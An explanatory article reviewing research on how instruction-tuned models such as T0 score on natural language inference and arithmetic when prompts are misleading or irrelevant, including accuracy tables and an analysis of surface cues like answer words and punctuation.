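# Zero-shot predictions of instruction-tuned language models under misleading prompts, and what they show about reliance on surface patterns

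## What is a misleading prompt, and why test a model with one?

A misleading prompt asks a language model to do one task, but the researcher scores the answer as if the prompt had asked for another. For example, the prompt might ask whether two sentences are grammatical, while the researcher scores the model's "yes" or "no" as an answer to whether the first sentence supports the second. A person who followed the instructions would give many answers that are scored as wrong. Researchers use misleading prompts to test whether a model's good answers depend on what its instructions mean.

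In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) ran this test on models with 235 million to 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The final version of the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2022.

### From predicting words to taking requests

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. During pretraining, developers give the model an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, hide some of the tokens, and adjust the model's parameters so that it assigns more probability to the hidden tokens. This process does not reward the model for carrying out requests. A pretrained model given a question may continue with another question, because the web has many lists of questions.

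For some years, the usual way to make a language model do a particular task was to train it further on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead described the task in the input text, called the prompt. They called the set-up few-shot when the prompt also included solved examples, typically 10 to 100, and zero-shot when it included only a description. Other researchers use "few-shot" more loosely. Webson and Pavlick, for example, used the solved examples to update the parameters of most of their models, as a very small training set. "Zero-shot" is stricter and means that the model gets no solved examples of the task and no further training on it. A misleading prompt has the most effect in the zero-shot setting, because a solved example can reveal the real task whatever the instruction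 says.

Instruction tuning, which followed in 2021, is further training of a pretrained model on many tasks, each phrased as a request in ordinary language. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a 137-billion-parameter Google model on more than 60 datasets in this form, with requests such as "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" They wanted a model that would follow instructions even for tasks it had not been trained on. Researchers check for this with a held-out task, a whole type of task that they exclude from the tuning and use as the test.

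### The task, the template and the score

The held-out task in the misleading-prompt experiments is natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one text, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. If it does, the premise entails the hypothesis. Webson and Pavlick open their paper with two headlines, the premise "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet" and the hypothesis "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq." An ordinary reader sees at once that the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

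That pair is the first training example in Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), the expert-written dataset used for the main results. RTE has two labels, entailed and not entailed, so random guessing gets about half the items right.

To give a model a premise and hypothesis, the researcher inserts them into a template, a fixed wording with a slot for each. The researcher also picks target words to stand for the labels, usually "yes" for entailed and "no" for not entailed. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) had already defined both steps formally. Its "pattern" *P* turns an input *x* into a text with one gap, and its "verbalizer" *v* maps each label *l* to a word. The model's answer is the label whose word *v*(*l*) is most probable given *P*(*x*).

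When this scoring method uses whole target words instead of a gap, it is called rank classification. It can record an answer that the model would be unlikely to write as its first word. Suppose a model reads the Iraq pair in a sensible template and gives the next word a probability of 0.30 for "The", 0.20 for "It", 0.05 for "yes" and 0.03 for "no", with the rest spread thinly over the vocabulary (the numbers are invented). If the model wrote freely, its most likely first word would be "The". Rank classification compares only "yes" and "no", so the scorer records "yes", the more probable of the two, and the model gets this item wrong.

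Under rank classification, every prompt yields a "yes" or a "no", even if the prompt makes no sense, and the model cannot ask what the researcher wants. Wei and colleagues pointed out that a model may also spread its probability over many ways of saying yes, which leaves little for the exact word "yes". Webson and Pavlick found a similar problem with GPT-3, which often ranked "yes" above "no" but "Yes" below "No" for the same item. Accuracy under rank classification therefore depends on which of two particular words is more likely, and the model might have given a different answer if it had generated text freely.

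### The hypothesis that prompts work as instructions

Webson and Pavlick imagine a person who sees the Iraq headlines, must respond 0 or 1, and is rewarded for correct answers, but gets no explanation of the task. That person would need many tries to work out what to do. If asked whether the first headline makes the second definitely correct, the same person could answer straight away. The hypothesis under test is that prompts help models as task instructions help people, so that a model does better because it uses the meaning of the text around the input to work out what to do.

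Webson and Pavlick name three groups who had argued for it. One is Brown and colleagues, who observed that people seldom need a large labelled dataset to learn a language task, since a brief directive is often enough. They wanted language systems to have the same fluidity, but they left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from its prompt or only recognises a pattern from its training.

Schick and Schütze used restaurant reviews to show how a task description helps. One review, labeled A, praises the best pizza the writer has ever had. Another, labeled B, complains that you can get better sushi for half the price. A third calls the pizza average and not worth the price. The two labeled examples aren't enough to determine the third review's label, because the labels might separate pizza from sushi or mark some other difference. Once we know the task is to spot whether a review mentions prices,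 the label is clearly B.

The most direct evidence came from *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021), which turned written instructions that researchers had given to paid online workers into 61 tasks. People who followed the instructions got more than 96% of a sample right. Models given the instructions did 19% better on unseen tasks than models without them. But the instructions included both worked examples and a description of the task, and Webson and Pavlick object that the examples account for most of the benefit to GPT-3.

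In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (October 2021), Sanh, Webson and colleagues called this "the leading hypothesis" about why prompts succeed. They declined to endorse it, saying only that prompts are a natural format for training on many tasks at once.

### Five kinds of template

If a model relies on the meaning of an instruction, changing that meaning should change its score. To test this, Webson and Pavlick wrote five kinds of templates. An instructive template describes NLI as one might to a newcomer. A moderately misleading template describes a task that resembles NLI but has different answers, and an extremely misleading one describes an unrelated task. An irrelevant template puts a stray sentence between the premise and hypothesis. A null template adds no words. The table shows the Iraq pair under one template of each kind, with the reply of a literal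 follower, an imagined respondent who follows the template exactly.

| Kind | What the model reads | Literal follower's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet. Are we justified in saying that "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq"? | No |
| Moderately misleading | No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet. Can that be paraphrased as: "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq"? | No |
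| Extremely misleading | No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet. Is this grammatically correct? Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq. | Yes |
| Irrelevant | No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet. Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq"? | Nothing to follow |
| Null | No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet. Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq. | Nothing to follow |

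For this pair, the correct answer is "no" under both the paraphrase template and the proper instruction, so we could not tell from a "no" which question the model had answered. The test has to measure accuracy over the whole dataset, which includes pairs where the two questions have different answers.

The gap between literal answers and correct NLI answers depends on the template. Experts wrote RTE in grammatical English, so a model that follows the grammar template literally says "yes" to every item. Webson and Pavlick calculate that these answers score 52.7% when marked as NLI answers, because that is the share of pairs that are entailed. Another of their extreme templates asks "Is this French?" A model that follows it literally says "no" to every item and scores 47.3%, the share of pairs that are not entailed.

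For the moderately misleading templates, one of the two researchers labelled 30 training pairs by hand and found 17 entailments but only one paraphrase. Someone following the paraphrase template would say "yes" once and "no" 29 times, and would match the NLI labels on 14 of the 30 pairs, again about the same as guessing. The template that asks "Can that be summarized as" the hypothesis is less misleading. Five of the 30 pairs counted as summaries on a strict reading and eight on a lenient one. If all of those were also entailments, as fair summaries should be, following the template would match the NLI labels on 18 or 21 pairs (60% or 70%). A fairly good score under that template is therefore weaker evidence that a model is ignoring the instruction.

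A reader who understands and obeys the prompt should therefore do well on NLI with an instructive template and noticeably worse with a misleading one. Irrelevant and null templates contain no request to obey. Webson and Pavlick expected people to do worse with those too, but that assumption needs its own test. They treated a performance gap between the kinds of template as necessary for understanding, but not sufficient. Concluding that a model lacks understanding because it shows no gap is also open to dispute.

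Any such comparison can go wrong if the templates differ in more than meaning. A surface cue is a feature, such as punctuation, format or the choice of answer words, that can affect the answer regardless of the instruction's meaning. To control for such cues, Webson and Pavlick used "yes" and "no" as the target words in every template comparison and mostly put the premise before the hypothesis. They gave the irrelevant templates quotation marks and a question mark, which is why the zoning example in the table reads oddly. Except in a separate study of punctuation, they wrote all the templates they report before running the evaluation, so that they could not change the wording afterwards to make the results more appealing.

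### Why T0 was a fair subject

The zero-shot version of the test needs an unusual model, one that can do NLI without examples but has not been trained on it. The model must be able to do the task because we can't learn anything about templates from a model that fails under all of them. It should not have been trained on NLI because a model trained on thousands of premise–hypothesis pairs could learn to recognise the format and answer the usual question, whatever the surrounding words say. If NLI is left out of the tuning, the prompt is, at least on the face of it, the obvious source of information about which question to answer.

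T0 was a suitable model to test. Sanh and colleagues built it within BigScience, an open research project outside the large technology companies. Albert Webson, a joint first author of the T0 paper, later helped to test the model. The team started from T5, an existing model with 11 billion parameters. T5 had first trained on a trillion tokens of web text by filling in missing words, then on another 100 billion tokens by continuing text. The team then instruction-tuned it on 39 datasets, with an average of about eight templates each. Thirty-six volunteers from 24 institutions wrote the templates, under the main rule that a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task should understand them. The team also made a smaller T0 with 3 billion parameters.

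T0's training excluded four types of task: NLI, working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing the best ending for a passage, and telling apart the senses of a word. Sanh and colleagues chose NLI because people can also do it without being taught. T0++ was trained on a larger mixture of 55 datasets. BigScience's published description of the models lists the additions, which include BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and datasets for the other three held-out types, but no NLI.

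NLI may not have been wholly new to these models. All versions of T0 trained on three datasets of paraphrase judgements. Wei and colleagues removed such data whenever they tested their own model on NLI, because they considered the two tasks too similar. Sanh and colleagues kept it, arguing that entailment runs in one direction while a paraphrase has to hold in both. They manually checked RTE and a harder NLI dataset and found almost no entailed pairs that were also paraphrases. They also cited earlier work in which training on paraphrases before RTE lowered the RTE score. Some RTE text had also been in T5's web data. A search matched 156 of 3,000 hypotheses, mostly short facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". This leak is small, since it covers only about 5% of items and does not include the NLI question.

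T0 was trained to judge paraphrases, rate sentiment, and sort news by topic, with sport as one of the topics. Several of the misleading templates ask for these same tasks. A template that asks whether one sentence paraphrases another therefore gives T0 a task it was trained on in place of one it was not.

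## How well did instruction-tuned models score under misleading prompts?

The smallest instruction-tuned model that Webson and Pavlick tested did about as well on NLI with the wrong question in the prompt as with the right one. Two larger models scored lower on average under misleading prompts, but with some of those prompts they still scored far above what a model that followed the prompt literally would. All three models date from 2021, so the results are for an early generation of instruction-tuned models.

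The models were T0 3B and T0 11B, which have 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, and T0++, which is the same size as T0 11B. Each model answered every pair in the RTE validation set, which is held out for measuring accuracy. The set contains 277 pairs, according to the list of datasets in *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025). Since 52.7% of the pairs are entailed, the right answer is "yes" for 146 of them and "no" for 131. This is consistent with *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020), where the more common answer makes up 52.9% of one half of the set and 52.5% of the other.

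Each model was tested on the set 27 times, once per template: ten instructive, five moderately misleading, five extremely misleading, five irrelevant and two null. One null template puts the premise first and the other puts the hypothesis first. In their few-shot experiments, Webson and Pavlick repeated every template with different samples of training examples so that one lucky sample could not decide the result. Zero-shot tests use no training examples, so each template gives each model a single score. Each of the 277 pairs is worth about a third of a percentage point, and a score near 70% has a margin of error of roughly five points either way, so small differences between two templates deserve little weight.

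### Why GPT-3 and the other untuned models drop out

Webson and Pavlick also tested models without instruction tuning, including the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. With zero shots, these models did only marginally better than guessing, whatever the template. Webson and Pavlick matched the zero-shot RTE score that Brown and colleagues had published for GPT-3 only when they used the exact prompt from that paper. Every other prompt they tried, including sensible instructions, gave chance-level results, and they concluded that the published prompt was "highly cherry-picked".

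In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten prompts for RTE. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the prompt that Brown and colleagues had used, below the published 63.5%, and a median of 53.0% with the other nine. T5 averaged 53.0% on RTE before instruction tuning turned it into T0 11B, which averaged 80.8%.

Scores this close to chance cannot fall much further under a bad instruction, a problem Webson and Pavlick call a lack of competence. They had to put 16 solved examples in the prompt to get GPT-3 to a usable level, which raised its average to 65% with instructive templates and to 62–63% with misleading and irrelevant ones. This was no longer a zero-shot test, so only the T0 models remained for the comparison.

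### Average scores by kind of template

Webson and Pavlick list the accuracy of every template in an appendix. The averages below are calculated from that list, with the lowest and highest scores for each kind of template in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| Kind of template | T0 3B | T0 11B | T0++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 65.7 (62–71) | 75.7 (69–81) | 82.4 (77–87) |
| Moderately misleading | 65.3 (64–70) | 71.0 (67–73) | 73.1 (70–76) |
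| Extremely misleading | 64.8 (57–70) | 61.4 (53–68) | 63.5 (48–78) |
| Irrelevant | 60.5 (55–68) | 63.1 (56–70) | 57.7 (48–72) |
| Null | 62.3 (60–64) | 63.9 (62–66) | 62.3 (60–64) |

Replacing a proper instruction with a misleading one lowered T0 3B's score by less than one point on average, even when the new instruction had nothing to do with NLI. T0 11B's score fell by about 5 points with moderately misleading templates and 14 with extremely misleading ones. For T0++, the drops were 9 and 19 points.

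The larger models outperform the smaller ones almost only on templates that ask for NLI or something close to it. From T0 3B to T0++, which is larger and was trained on more data, the average score rises by 17 points on instructive templates and 8 on moderately misleading ones, but falls by 1 point on extremely misleading templates and 3 on irrelevant ones.

T0 3B, the smallest model, was the least sensitive to the instruction even after allowing for its weaker performance. It beat the 52.7% that comes from always saying "yes" by only 13 points, compared with 30 for T0++, so it had less to lose. But it kept 97% of that margin with moderately misleading templates and 93% with extremely misleading ones. T0 11B kept 80% and 38% of its margin, and T0++ kept 69% and 36%.

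These zero-shot gaps mostly closed after Webson and Pavlick trained T0++ on 16 solved examples. Its average score with irrelevant templates rose from 58% to 82%, close to the 83% it reached with instructive ones. With extremely misleading templates, it averaged 80%.

The appendix gives the same two null-template accuracies, 64.26% and 60.29%, for T0 3B and T0++. Two models of different sizes could tie on both templates by chance, but a copying error seems more likely. Any error is probably in the T0 3B rows, because Webson and Pavlick report a significant difference between instructive and null templates for that model, but the difference is not significant in a *t*-test on the printed scores (*t* is about 1.6, where 2.2 would be needed). It is safer to draw no conclusion from T0 3B's null scores.

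### Which differences are statistically significant?

Webson and Pavlick first tested whether scores differed among the kinds of template, using analysis of variance and the Kruskal–Wallis test, which works on ranks and makes fewer assumptions about how the scores are distributed. Where they found a difference, they compared kinds in pairs with a *t*-test and its rank-based counterpart, the Wilcoxon test. They set the significance threshold at 0.05 and made it stricter to allow for the number of comparisons, because with enough comparisons some differences will look significant by chance. The *t*-test and the Wilcoxon test always agreed.

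For T0 3B, instructive templates were not significantly better than moderately misleading, extremely misleading or irrelevant ones. For T0 11B, they were significantly better than every other kind except moderately misleading ones. T0++ was the only model in the paper, in any setting, for which instructive templates significantly outperformed all four other kinds. Webson and Pavlick call this a positive result because it suggests that more instruction tuning can make a model more sensitive to what a prompt means.

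Webson and Pavlick state explicitly that failing to find a significant difference does not show that there is none. They base their argument on the size of the differences, and use "no practical difference" to mean that the scores are too close in absolute terms for a model that understands its instructions. This argument is convincing for T0 3B, where the gaps between instructive and misleading templates are 0.4 and 0.9 points.

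Webson and Pavlick also see no practical difference between instructive and moderately misleading templates for T0 11B, but the evidence is weaker for this model. The averages are 4.7 points apart, and a *t*-test on the printed scores falls just short of the usual significance threshold, before any correction (*t* is about 2.1, where 2.16 would be needed). With only ten instructive templates and five moderately misleading ones, the test could easily miss a real difference of this size. But scores for the ten instructive templates differ by up to 12 points, so the choice among good instructions could matter more than the choice between a good one and a moderately misleading one.

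Some of that variation might have been justified, because the instructive templates differ slightly in meaning. "Is it guaranteed true" requires certainty, while "Should we assume" allows a reasonable guess, but T0++ scored 82.3% with both. Webson and Pavlick deliberately mixed strict and loose wordings to see whether models could tell them apart, but dropped the question after finding that models failed to distinguish much more obvious differences.

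### What would a literal follower have scored?

Averages don't show how each score compares with the score a model would get by following the template. This comparison has to be made separately for each template, and at least a rough calculation is possible for four of the misleading ones.

| Question in the template | Literal follower | T0 3B | T0 11B | T0++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this grammatically correct? | 52.7 | 68.6 | 63.9 | 77.6 |
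| Is this French? | 47.3 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 48.4 |
| Can that be paraphrased as | about 51 | 63.9 | 72.6 | 76.2 |
| Can that be summarized as | about 64–74 | 64.6 | 66.8 | 69.7 |

Webson and Pavlick emphasize the grammar template most. With it, T0++ got 215 pairs right, whereas a model that answered the grammar question literally would have got 146. "Yes" is correct for only 146 pairs, so at least 69 of T0++'s correct answers must have been "no". T0++ gave those answers to a question about grammar even though the texts were ordinary English, and in every one of those pairs the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

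Someone who judged grammar strictly would still score close to 50%. They might call some of the texts ungrammatical, since newspaper headlines leave out words, but there is no reason for those texts to be the ones that are not entailed. T0++ scored 25 points higher than someone following the template literally would, a gap much too large to be noise. It was clearly using the relation between the premise and the hypothesis, which was not part of the template's question.

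Webson and Pavlick add that T0++ did just as well with this template as with a proper instruction, "Are we justified in saying that", with scores that differ by a single pair (215 against 214). But that instruction was the worst of the ten instructive templates for T0++, which weakens the comparison. The best, "Does this imply that", scored 86.6%. Webson and Pavlick anticipate this kind of objection, arguing that comparing averages is already generous to the models and that "existence proofs alone are still alarming".

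The result for "Is this French?" was very different. T0++ got 134 pairs right, just three more than a model that followed the prompt literally would. We would expect this score if T0++ followed the prompt almost perfectly, but also if it answered more or less at random. Accuracy alone can't separate these explanations, so we would need to know how often T0++ predicted "no".

There is some reason to suspect that the models were confused by the prompts rather than obeying them. Three of the irrelevant templates, which contain no request to obey, also lowered T0++'s score to between 48% and 51%. T0 11B got exactly 146 pairs right with the French template, as it would have by answering "yes" every time. If it did, it wrongly identified 277 English texts as French. Other combinations of answers could produce the same total, but the score is not evidence that the model obeyed the prompt.

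The estimate for the paraphrase template relies on Webson and Pavlick's hand count, which found one paraphrase in 30 pairs. If the validation set has the same share, it contains about nine paraphrases, and a model that followed the prompt literally would get about 140 pairs right, or 51%. T0++ scored 76% and T0 11B scored 73%. Thirty pairs is a small sample, so the true share could be a good deal higher, but even if it were one in six, a literal follower would score only 64%, well below both models. T0 3B is a less certain case because its score of 63.9% is about what a literal follower would get at that higher share.

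The paraphrase result is in one way stronger evidence than the grammar result. None of the datasets in T0++'s instruction tuning asked it to judge grammar, so it may have been unable to follow the grammar template. It had been trained to judge paraphrases, so lack of practice does not easily explain why it answered the NLI question when the prompt asked for a paraphrase judgement. The same is true of "Is the sentiment positive?", since T0++ was also trained on sentiment tasks. It scored 73.7% on NLI with that prompt. The pairs have no sentiment labels, so the score for literal answers is unknown, but there is no obvious reason why positive news would be entailed much more often than negative news.

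We can't tell from the scores on the summary template whether the models followed its instruction. Based on the hand count of summaries, we estimate that a model that followed the instruction literally would score between 64% and 74% on the validation set, and all three models scored within that range.

T0++ averaged only 63.5% under extremely misleading templates, but its scores varied widely between them. It scored in the seventies on the templates about grammar and sentiment, near chance on those about French (48.4%) and sports news (53.1%), and close to the average only on one that asks whether the paragraph starts with "the" (65.0%). Its scores on irrelevant templates varied just as much. It scored 72.2% when the sentence between the premise and hypothesis was a complaint about inflections in Middle English. Webson and Pavlick found it hard to imagine a person doing so well with that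 prompt, but their guess needs checking against actual people. Explaining why some irrelevant sentences lower scores much less than others would require looking at the cues in the templates.

T0++ had its lowest average accuracy with irrelevant templates, which gave it no instruction to follow. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that a model followed the instruction in its prompt.

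### The same test with pronouns

Webson and Pavlick repeated the zero-shot comparison on another of T0's held-out tasks, working out what a pronoun refers to, using the Winograd Schema Challenge. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) quote one example in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*: "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset." Webson and Pavlick used the version from *SuperGLUE* (2019), a collection of language-understanding tests. This version marks one pronoun and one noun, and the model must decide whether the pronoun refers to the noun.

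T0 averaged 62.1% with eight instructive templates, such as "Does 'he' refer to Jim?", and 62.0% with eight extremely misleading ones, such as "Did 'he' marry Jim?" and "Can 'he' rent a car with Jim?" (with each item's own pronoun and noun in place of "he" and "Jim"). The difference was not significant. At first sight, T0 seems even less sensitive to misleading prompts here than T0 11B was on RTE, where scores with the two kinds of template were 14 points apart.

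But T0 could hardly do the task. The validation set has only 104 items, and always giving the more common answer gets about 64% of them right. Liu and colleagues point out that the test's official baseline, built on Google's earlier model BERT, only matched that score. T0's average is slightly below it, and its best instructive template reached 67.3%, or 70 of the 104 items. The same problem ruled out GPT-3 on RTE.

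The result looks even weaker in the individual scores. Five of the eight misleading templates gave the same accuracy, 63.5%, or 66 items correct. That would happen if T0 gave the same answer to every item under all five. If that answer was "no", it was also the literally correct reply to most questions about whether "he" married Jim or was Jim's mother. These results, which Webson and Pavlick call preliminary, add little to the case that T0 ignored its instructions.

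### Misleading prompts in arithmetic

Misleading wording hurt performance far more in an experiment with arithmetic. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of placing a short phrase, called a trigger, between a question and the model's answer. Using Webson and Pavlick's categories, they compared instructive, misleading and irrelevant triggers on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. The model was text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.

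The model first read the problem and the trigger, and wrote the most likely continuation. The researchers then added a phrase to prompt for a numerical answer, and scored the first number the model produced. Unlike rank classification, this method lets the model write out its working and makes a correct guess very unlikely.

With no trigger, the model solved 17.7% of the problems. "Let's think step by step" raised this to 78.7%, and the nine instructive triggers averaged 67%. The four misleading triggers, including "Don't think. Just feel." (18.8%) and "Let's count the number of 'a' in the question" (16.7%), averaged 16%. The three irrelevant triggers, including a remark about a good restaurant nearby (17.5%), averaged 15%.

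A gap of about 50 points between instructive and misleading wording is much larger than any in the T0 experiments. It rules out the general claim that instruction-tuned models of that period did equally well regardless of the prompt's wording. But the two experiments changed different things. Webson and Pavlick's misleading templates replaced the question the model was supposed to answer, whereas Kojima and colleagues changed only the words that led into the answer. The arithmetic problem stayed intact, so the model always had a clear statement of its task.

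The good triggers got the model to write out intermediate steps, which need not depend on understanding an instruction. The word "First" followed by a comma scored 77.3%, nearly as much as the best full sentence. It contains no instruction, but it is a natural way to begin a list of steps. The misleading and irrelevant triggers mostly left the model's score about the same as with no trigger, although "By using the fact that the earth is round," lowered it to 9.3%.

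Another misleading trigger was an instruction to think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. A model that could solve the problems and followed this instruction literally would have scored zero. The model scored 18.7%, one percentage point more than it did with no trigger. Since it got most of these problems wrong even without a trigger, its wrong answers are not evidence that it was following the instruction.

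## Which cues could lead to the right answer without the instruction?

A model that gets NLI answers right under a grammar prompt must be relying on something other than the instruction. It might be using the answer words, the template's punctuation and layout, regularities in the dataset, or habits from related tasks in its training. Any explanation has to account for two zero-shot results. T0 11B did clearly better than chance with null templates, which contain no instruction, so it must have used other cues. But T0++ did far worse when the template asked about French than when it asked about grammar, so such cues can fail under some templates.

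### Answer words

A pretrained model has already learned how "yes" and "no" are used. In ordinary text, "yes" presumably appears more often after statements that agree than after statements that conflict. Rank classification compares only these two words, so a model could beat chance on NLI without an instruction, just by assigning "yes" a higher probability after two texts that agree. Only two of the 27 zero-shot templates contain the phrase "yes or no".

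Webson and Pavlick studied this cue by keeping the template fixed and changing the target words. They used 13 word pairs in four categories.

| Category | Word for entailed / word for not entailed |
|---|---|
| Yes-no | yes/no |
| Yes-no-like | true/false, positive/negative, right/wrong, correct/incorrect, agree/disagree, good/bad |
| Arbitrary | B/C, cat/dog, she/he |
| Reversed | no/yes, false/true, negative/positive |

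This few-shot experiment included ALBERT, an older model with 235 million parameters. With the template "Are we justified in saying that" and 32 training examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher with yes/no as the answer words than with no/yes. Changing the kind of template made much less difference. With 32 examples and yes/no answers, ALBERT's median accuracy was 70.2% for instructive templates, 72.9% for irrelevant ones and 63.2% for null ones.

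T0 3B also depended more on the target words than on the template. It learned substantially faster from a template about whether the paragraph starts with "the", with yes/no as the answers, than from "Based on the previous passage, is it true that", with cat/dog as the answers. The cat/dog prompt contains the right question, so the model only has to learn which animal stands for which label. Yet with many such arbitrary pairs, models struggled to reach a median of 60% after 64 examples. Webson and Pavlick contrast this with an experiment in which adults learned, without verbal instructions, to match the larger of two quantities to a star and the smaller to a diamond, reaching 60% accuracy in 18 trials.

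A model sensitive to word meaning should learn slowly when "no" stands for entailed, and Webson and Pavlick count this slow learning as a positive result. But their models also learned more slowly with pairs such as agree/disagree and good/bad than with yes/no, and needed 256 examples to catch up. If only meaning mattered, these pairs should have worked almost as well as yes/no, so part of the cue seems to be the particular words "yes" and "no".

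These results are only indirect evidence about zero-shot behaviour, because they show how quickly a model learns from examples and the zero-shot test had none. All the zero-shot templates used "yes" and "no", so the target words cannot explain why T0++ did better with one template than another. The target words also don't indicate which pairs are entailed, so the model still has to use something about the texts to favour "yes" for the right pairs.

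Evidence is mixed on whether listing the possible answers in the prompt helps. *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting* (2022) tested T0 with prompts borrowed from other tasks and found that the model did better when the prompt listed the choices. Webson and Pavlick found that adding a hint such as "True or false?" often lowered accuracy.

### Wrong answers in the solved examples

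If answer words are a strong cue, solved examples might help a model mainly by showing which answers are allowed. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this with six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets that included RTE. They put 16 solved examples in the prompt and left the models' parameters unchanged. Given examples with inputs *x*₁ to *x*₁₆ and labels *y*₁ to *y*₁₆, the model's answer for a new input *x* was the label *y* with the highest probability

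*P*(*y* | *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*₁₆, *y*₁₆, *x*).

They called this the direct method. They also scored each model with a channel method, which picks the label that makes the input text most probable.

Min and colleagues then replaced the correct labels in the examples with random labels from the permitted set. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points for nearly all models. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. When they used random English words as labels instead, direct-method scores were 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels from the permitted set. Channel-method scores were at most 2 points lower. Direct scoring more closely matches the T0 experiments, and with that method, showing the permitted answers in the examples mattered more than whether each answer was correct.

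This is compatible with the target-word experiment, in which reversing "yes" and "no" did great damage, because the two experiments scored models differently. Webson and Pavlick also reversed the words in the test, so a model had to give up the usual meaning of "yes" to score well. Min and colleagues put wrong labels only in the examples and scored the test normally, so a model could score well by ignoring those labels. Both results make sense if models keep the usual link between a text and its answer word even when examples contradict it. This is an inference, since neither experiment tested the idea directly.

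Later work narrowed Min and colleagues' conclusion. Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, found that the effect of correct labels varies with the experimental set-up, including how wordy the template is and how large the model is. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) selected solved examples that resembled the test item, whereas Min and colleagues had picked theirs at random. With the similar examples, random labels lowered scores significantly on almost every dataset. Min and colleagues had themselves found an exception in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, which lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label in the examples was wrong. Models can therefore learn from the labels in some conditions, but they can often do much of the task without them.

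### Punctuation and layout

A passage followed by a sentence in quotation marks and a question mark looks like a request to check the sentence against the passage. Webson and Pavlick added this punctuation to their irrelevant templates to match the instructive ones, so they may have accidentally revealed the task.

To test whether punctuation was one such cue, Webson and Pavlick removed the quotation and question marks from irrelevant and instructive templates and repeated the few-shot training. ALBERT and T0 3B did much worse with the unpunctuated irrelevant templates, and for T0 3B the drop was significant at every number of examples. Neither model's scores changed significantly with instructive templates. For T5 3B, which had no instruction tuning, removing the marks made no significant difference with irrelevant templates and improved scores with instructive ones at 32 and 64 examples.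 So for two of the three models, punctuation mattered when the template had no instruction, and an instruction seemed to make up for missing punctuation.

Punctuation and the order of the texts also mattered. Many researchers had used an NLI template from Schick and Schütze that contains no instruction, only the hypothesis in quotation marks with a question mark, a gap for the answer, and the premise. Models learned as fast with it as with instructive templates, but learned poorly once the punctuation was removed. The punctuation seems to have helped, but ALBERT also learned well without it from a null template with the gap first, then the hypothesis, then the premise. Swapping the premise and hypothesis made this template the worst of all the null templates.

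The zero-shot scores are a stricter test, because all five irrelevant templates put the hypothesis in the same quotation marks and end with the same question mark. They differ only in the stray sentence between the premise and hypothesis. If the punctuation were enough to reveal the task, all five should give about the same accuracy. The table shows each template's accuracy in per cent.

| Stray sentence | T0 3B | T0 11B | T0++ |
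|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections in Middle English are annoying | 67.5 | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Do the gods love the pious because it is pious? | 66.1 | 69.3 | 67.1 |
| Single-family zoning is bad for American cities | 57.0 | 63.2 | 50.2 |
| Gauss's reply to Bolyai about geometry | 55.2 | 55.6 | 50.9 |
| Boiling bonito flakes makes the stock too strong | 56.7 | 57.4 | 48.0 |

The templates about inflections and the gods score higher than the other three in every model, at 66.1% to 72.2% compared with 48.0% to 63.2%. The gap between the two groups is six points for T0 11B, which could be noise, but 16 points, or 45 pairs, for T0++. If the order of the five templates were random, the same two would lead in all three models only one time in a hundred. Agreement is more likely than that because the models are closely related, but noise is still a poor explanation for such a consistent split.

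Punctuation cannot explain the split, and other simple features of the sentences do not fit it well. The question about the gods and the sentence about Gauss are almost the same length, at 22 and 21 words, but their scores are far apart. Whether the stray text is a question does not explain the split either, because the sentence about bonito flakes also ends in a question mark.

One possible explanation is that T0++ sometimes treated the stray sentence as the passage. A claim about zoning or fish stock hardly ever supports the hypothesis, so a model that checked the hypothesis against that claim would almost always answer "no". It would get about 131 pairs right, because that many are not entailed. T0++ got 139 right with the zoning sentence, 141 with Gauss and 133 with the bonito flakes. The complaint about inflections and the question about the gods may have been easier to ignore because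 they read less like factual passages. This is conjecture, and random answers would give similar totals, as with the French template.

Layout also complicates the comparison between moderately and extremely misleading templates. Four of the five moderate ones put the hypothesis in quotation marks at the end of the question, as most instructive templates do. The extreme ones finish the question, then add the hypothesis without quotation marks. The lower scores with extreme templates might therefore be partly due to their layout rather than their meaning.

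The template "Do most of the above words appear in the following passage?" helps to separate the two explanations because it asks a moderately misleading question in the layout of the extreme templates. T0++ scored 70.8% with it, within the range of the other moderate templates (69.7% to 76.2%) and well above the average for extreme ones (63.5%). T0 11B scored 71.8%, which was also typical of moderate templates. One template is not conclusive evidence, but the layout alone did not lower the scores.

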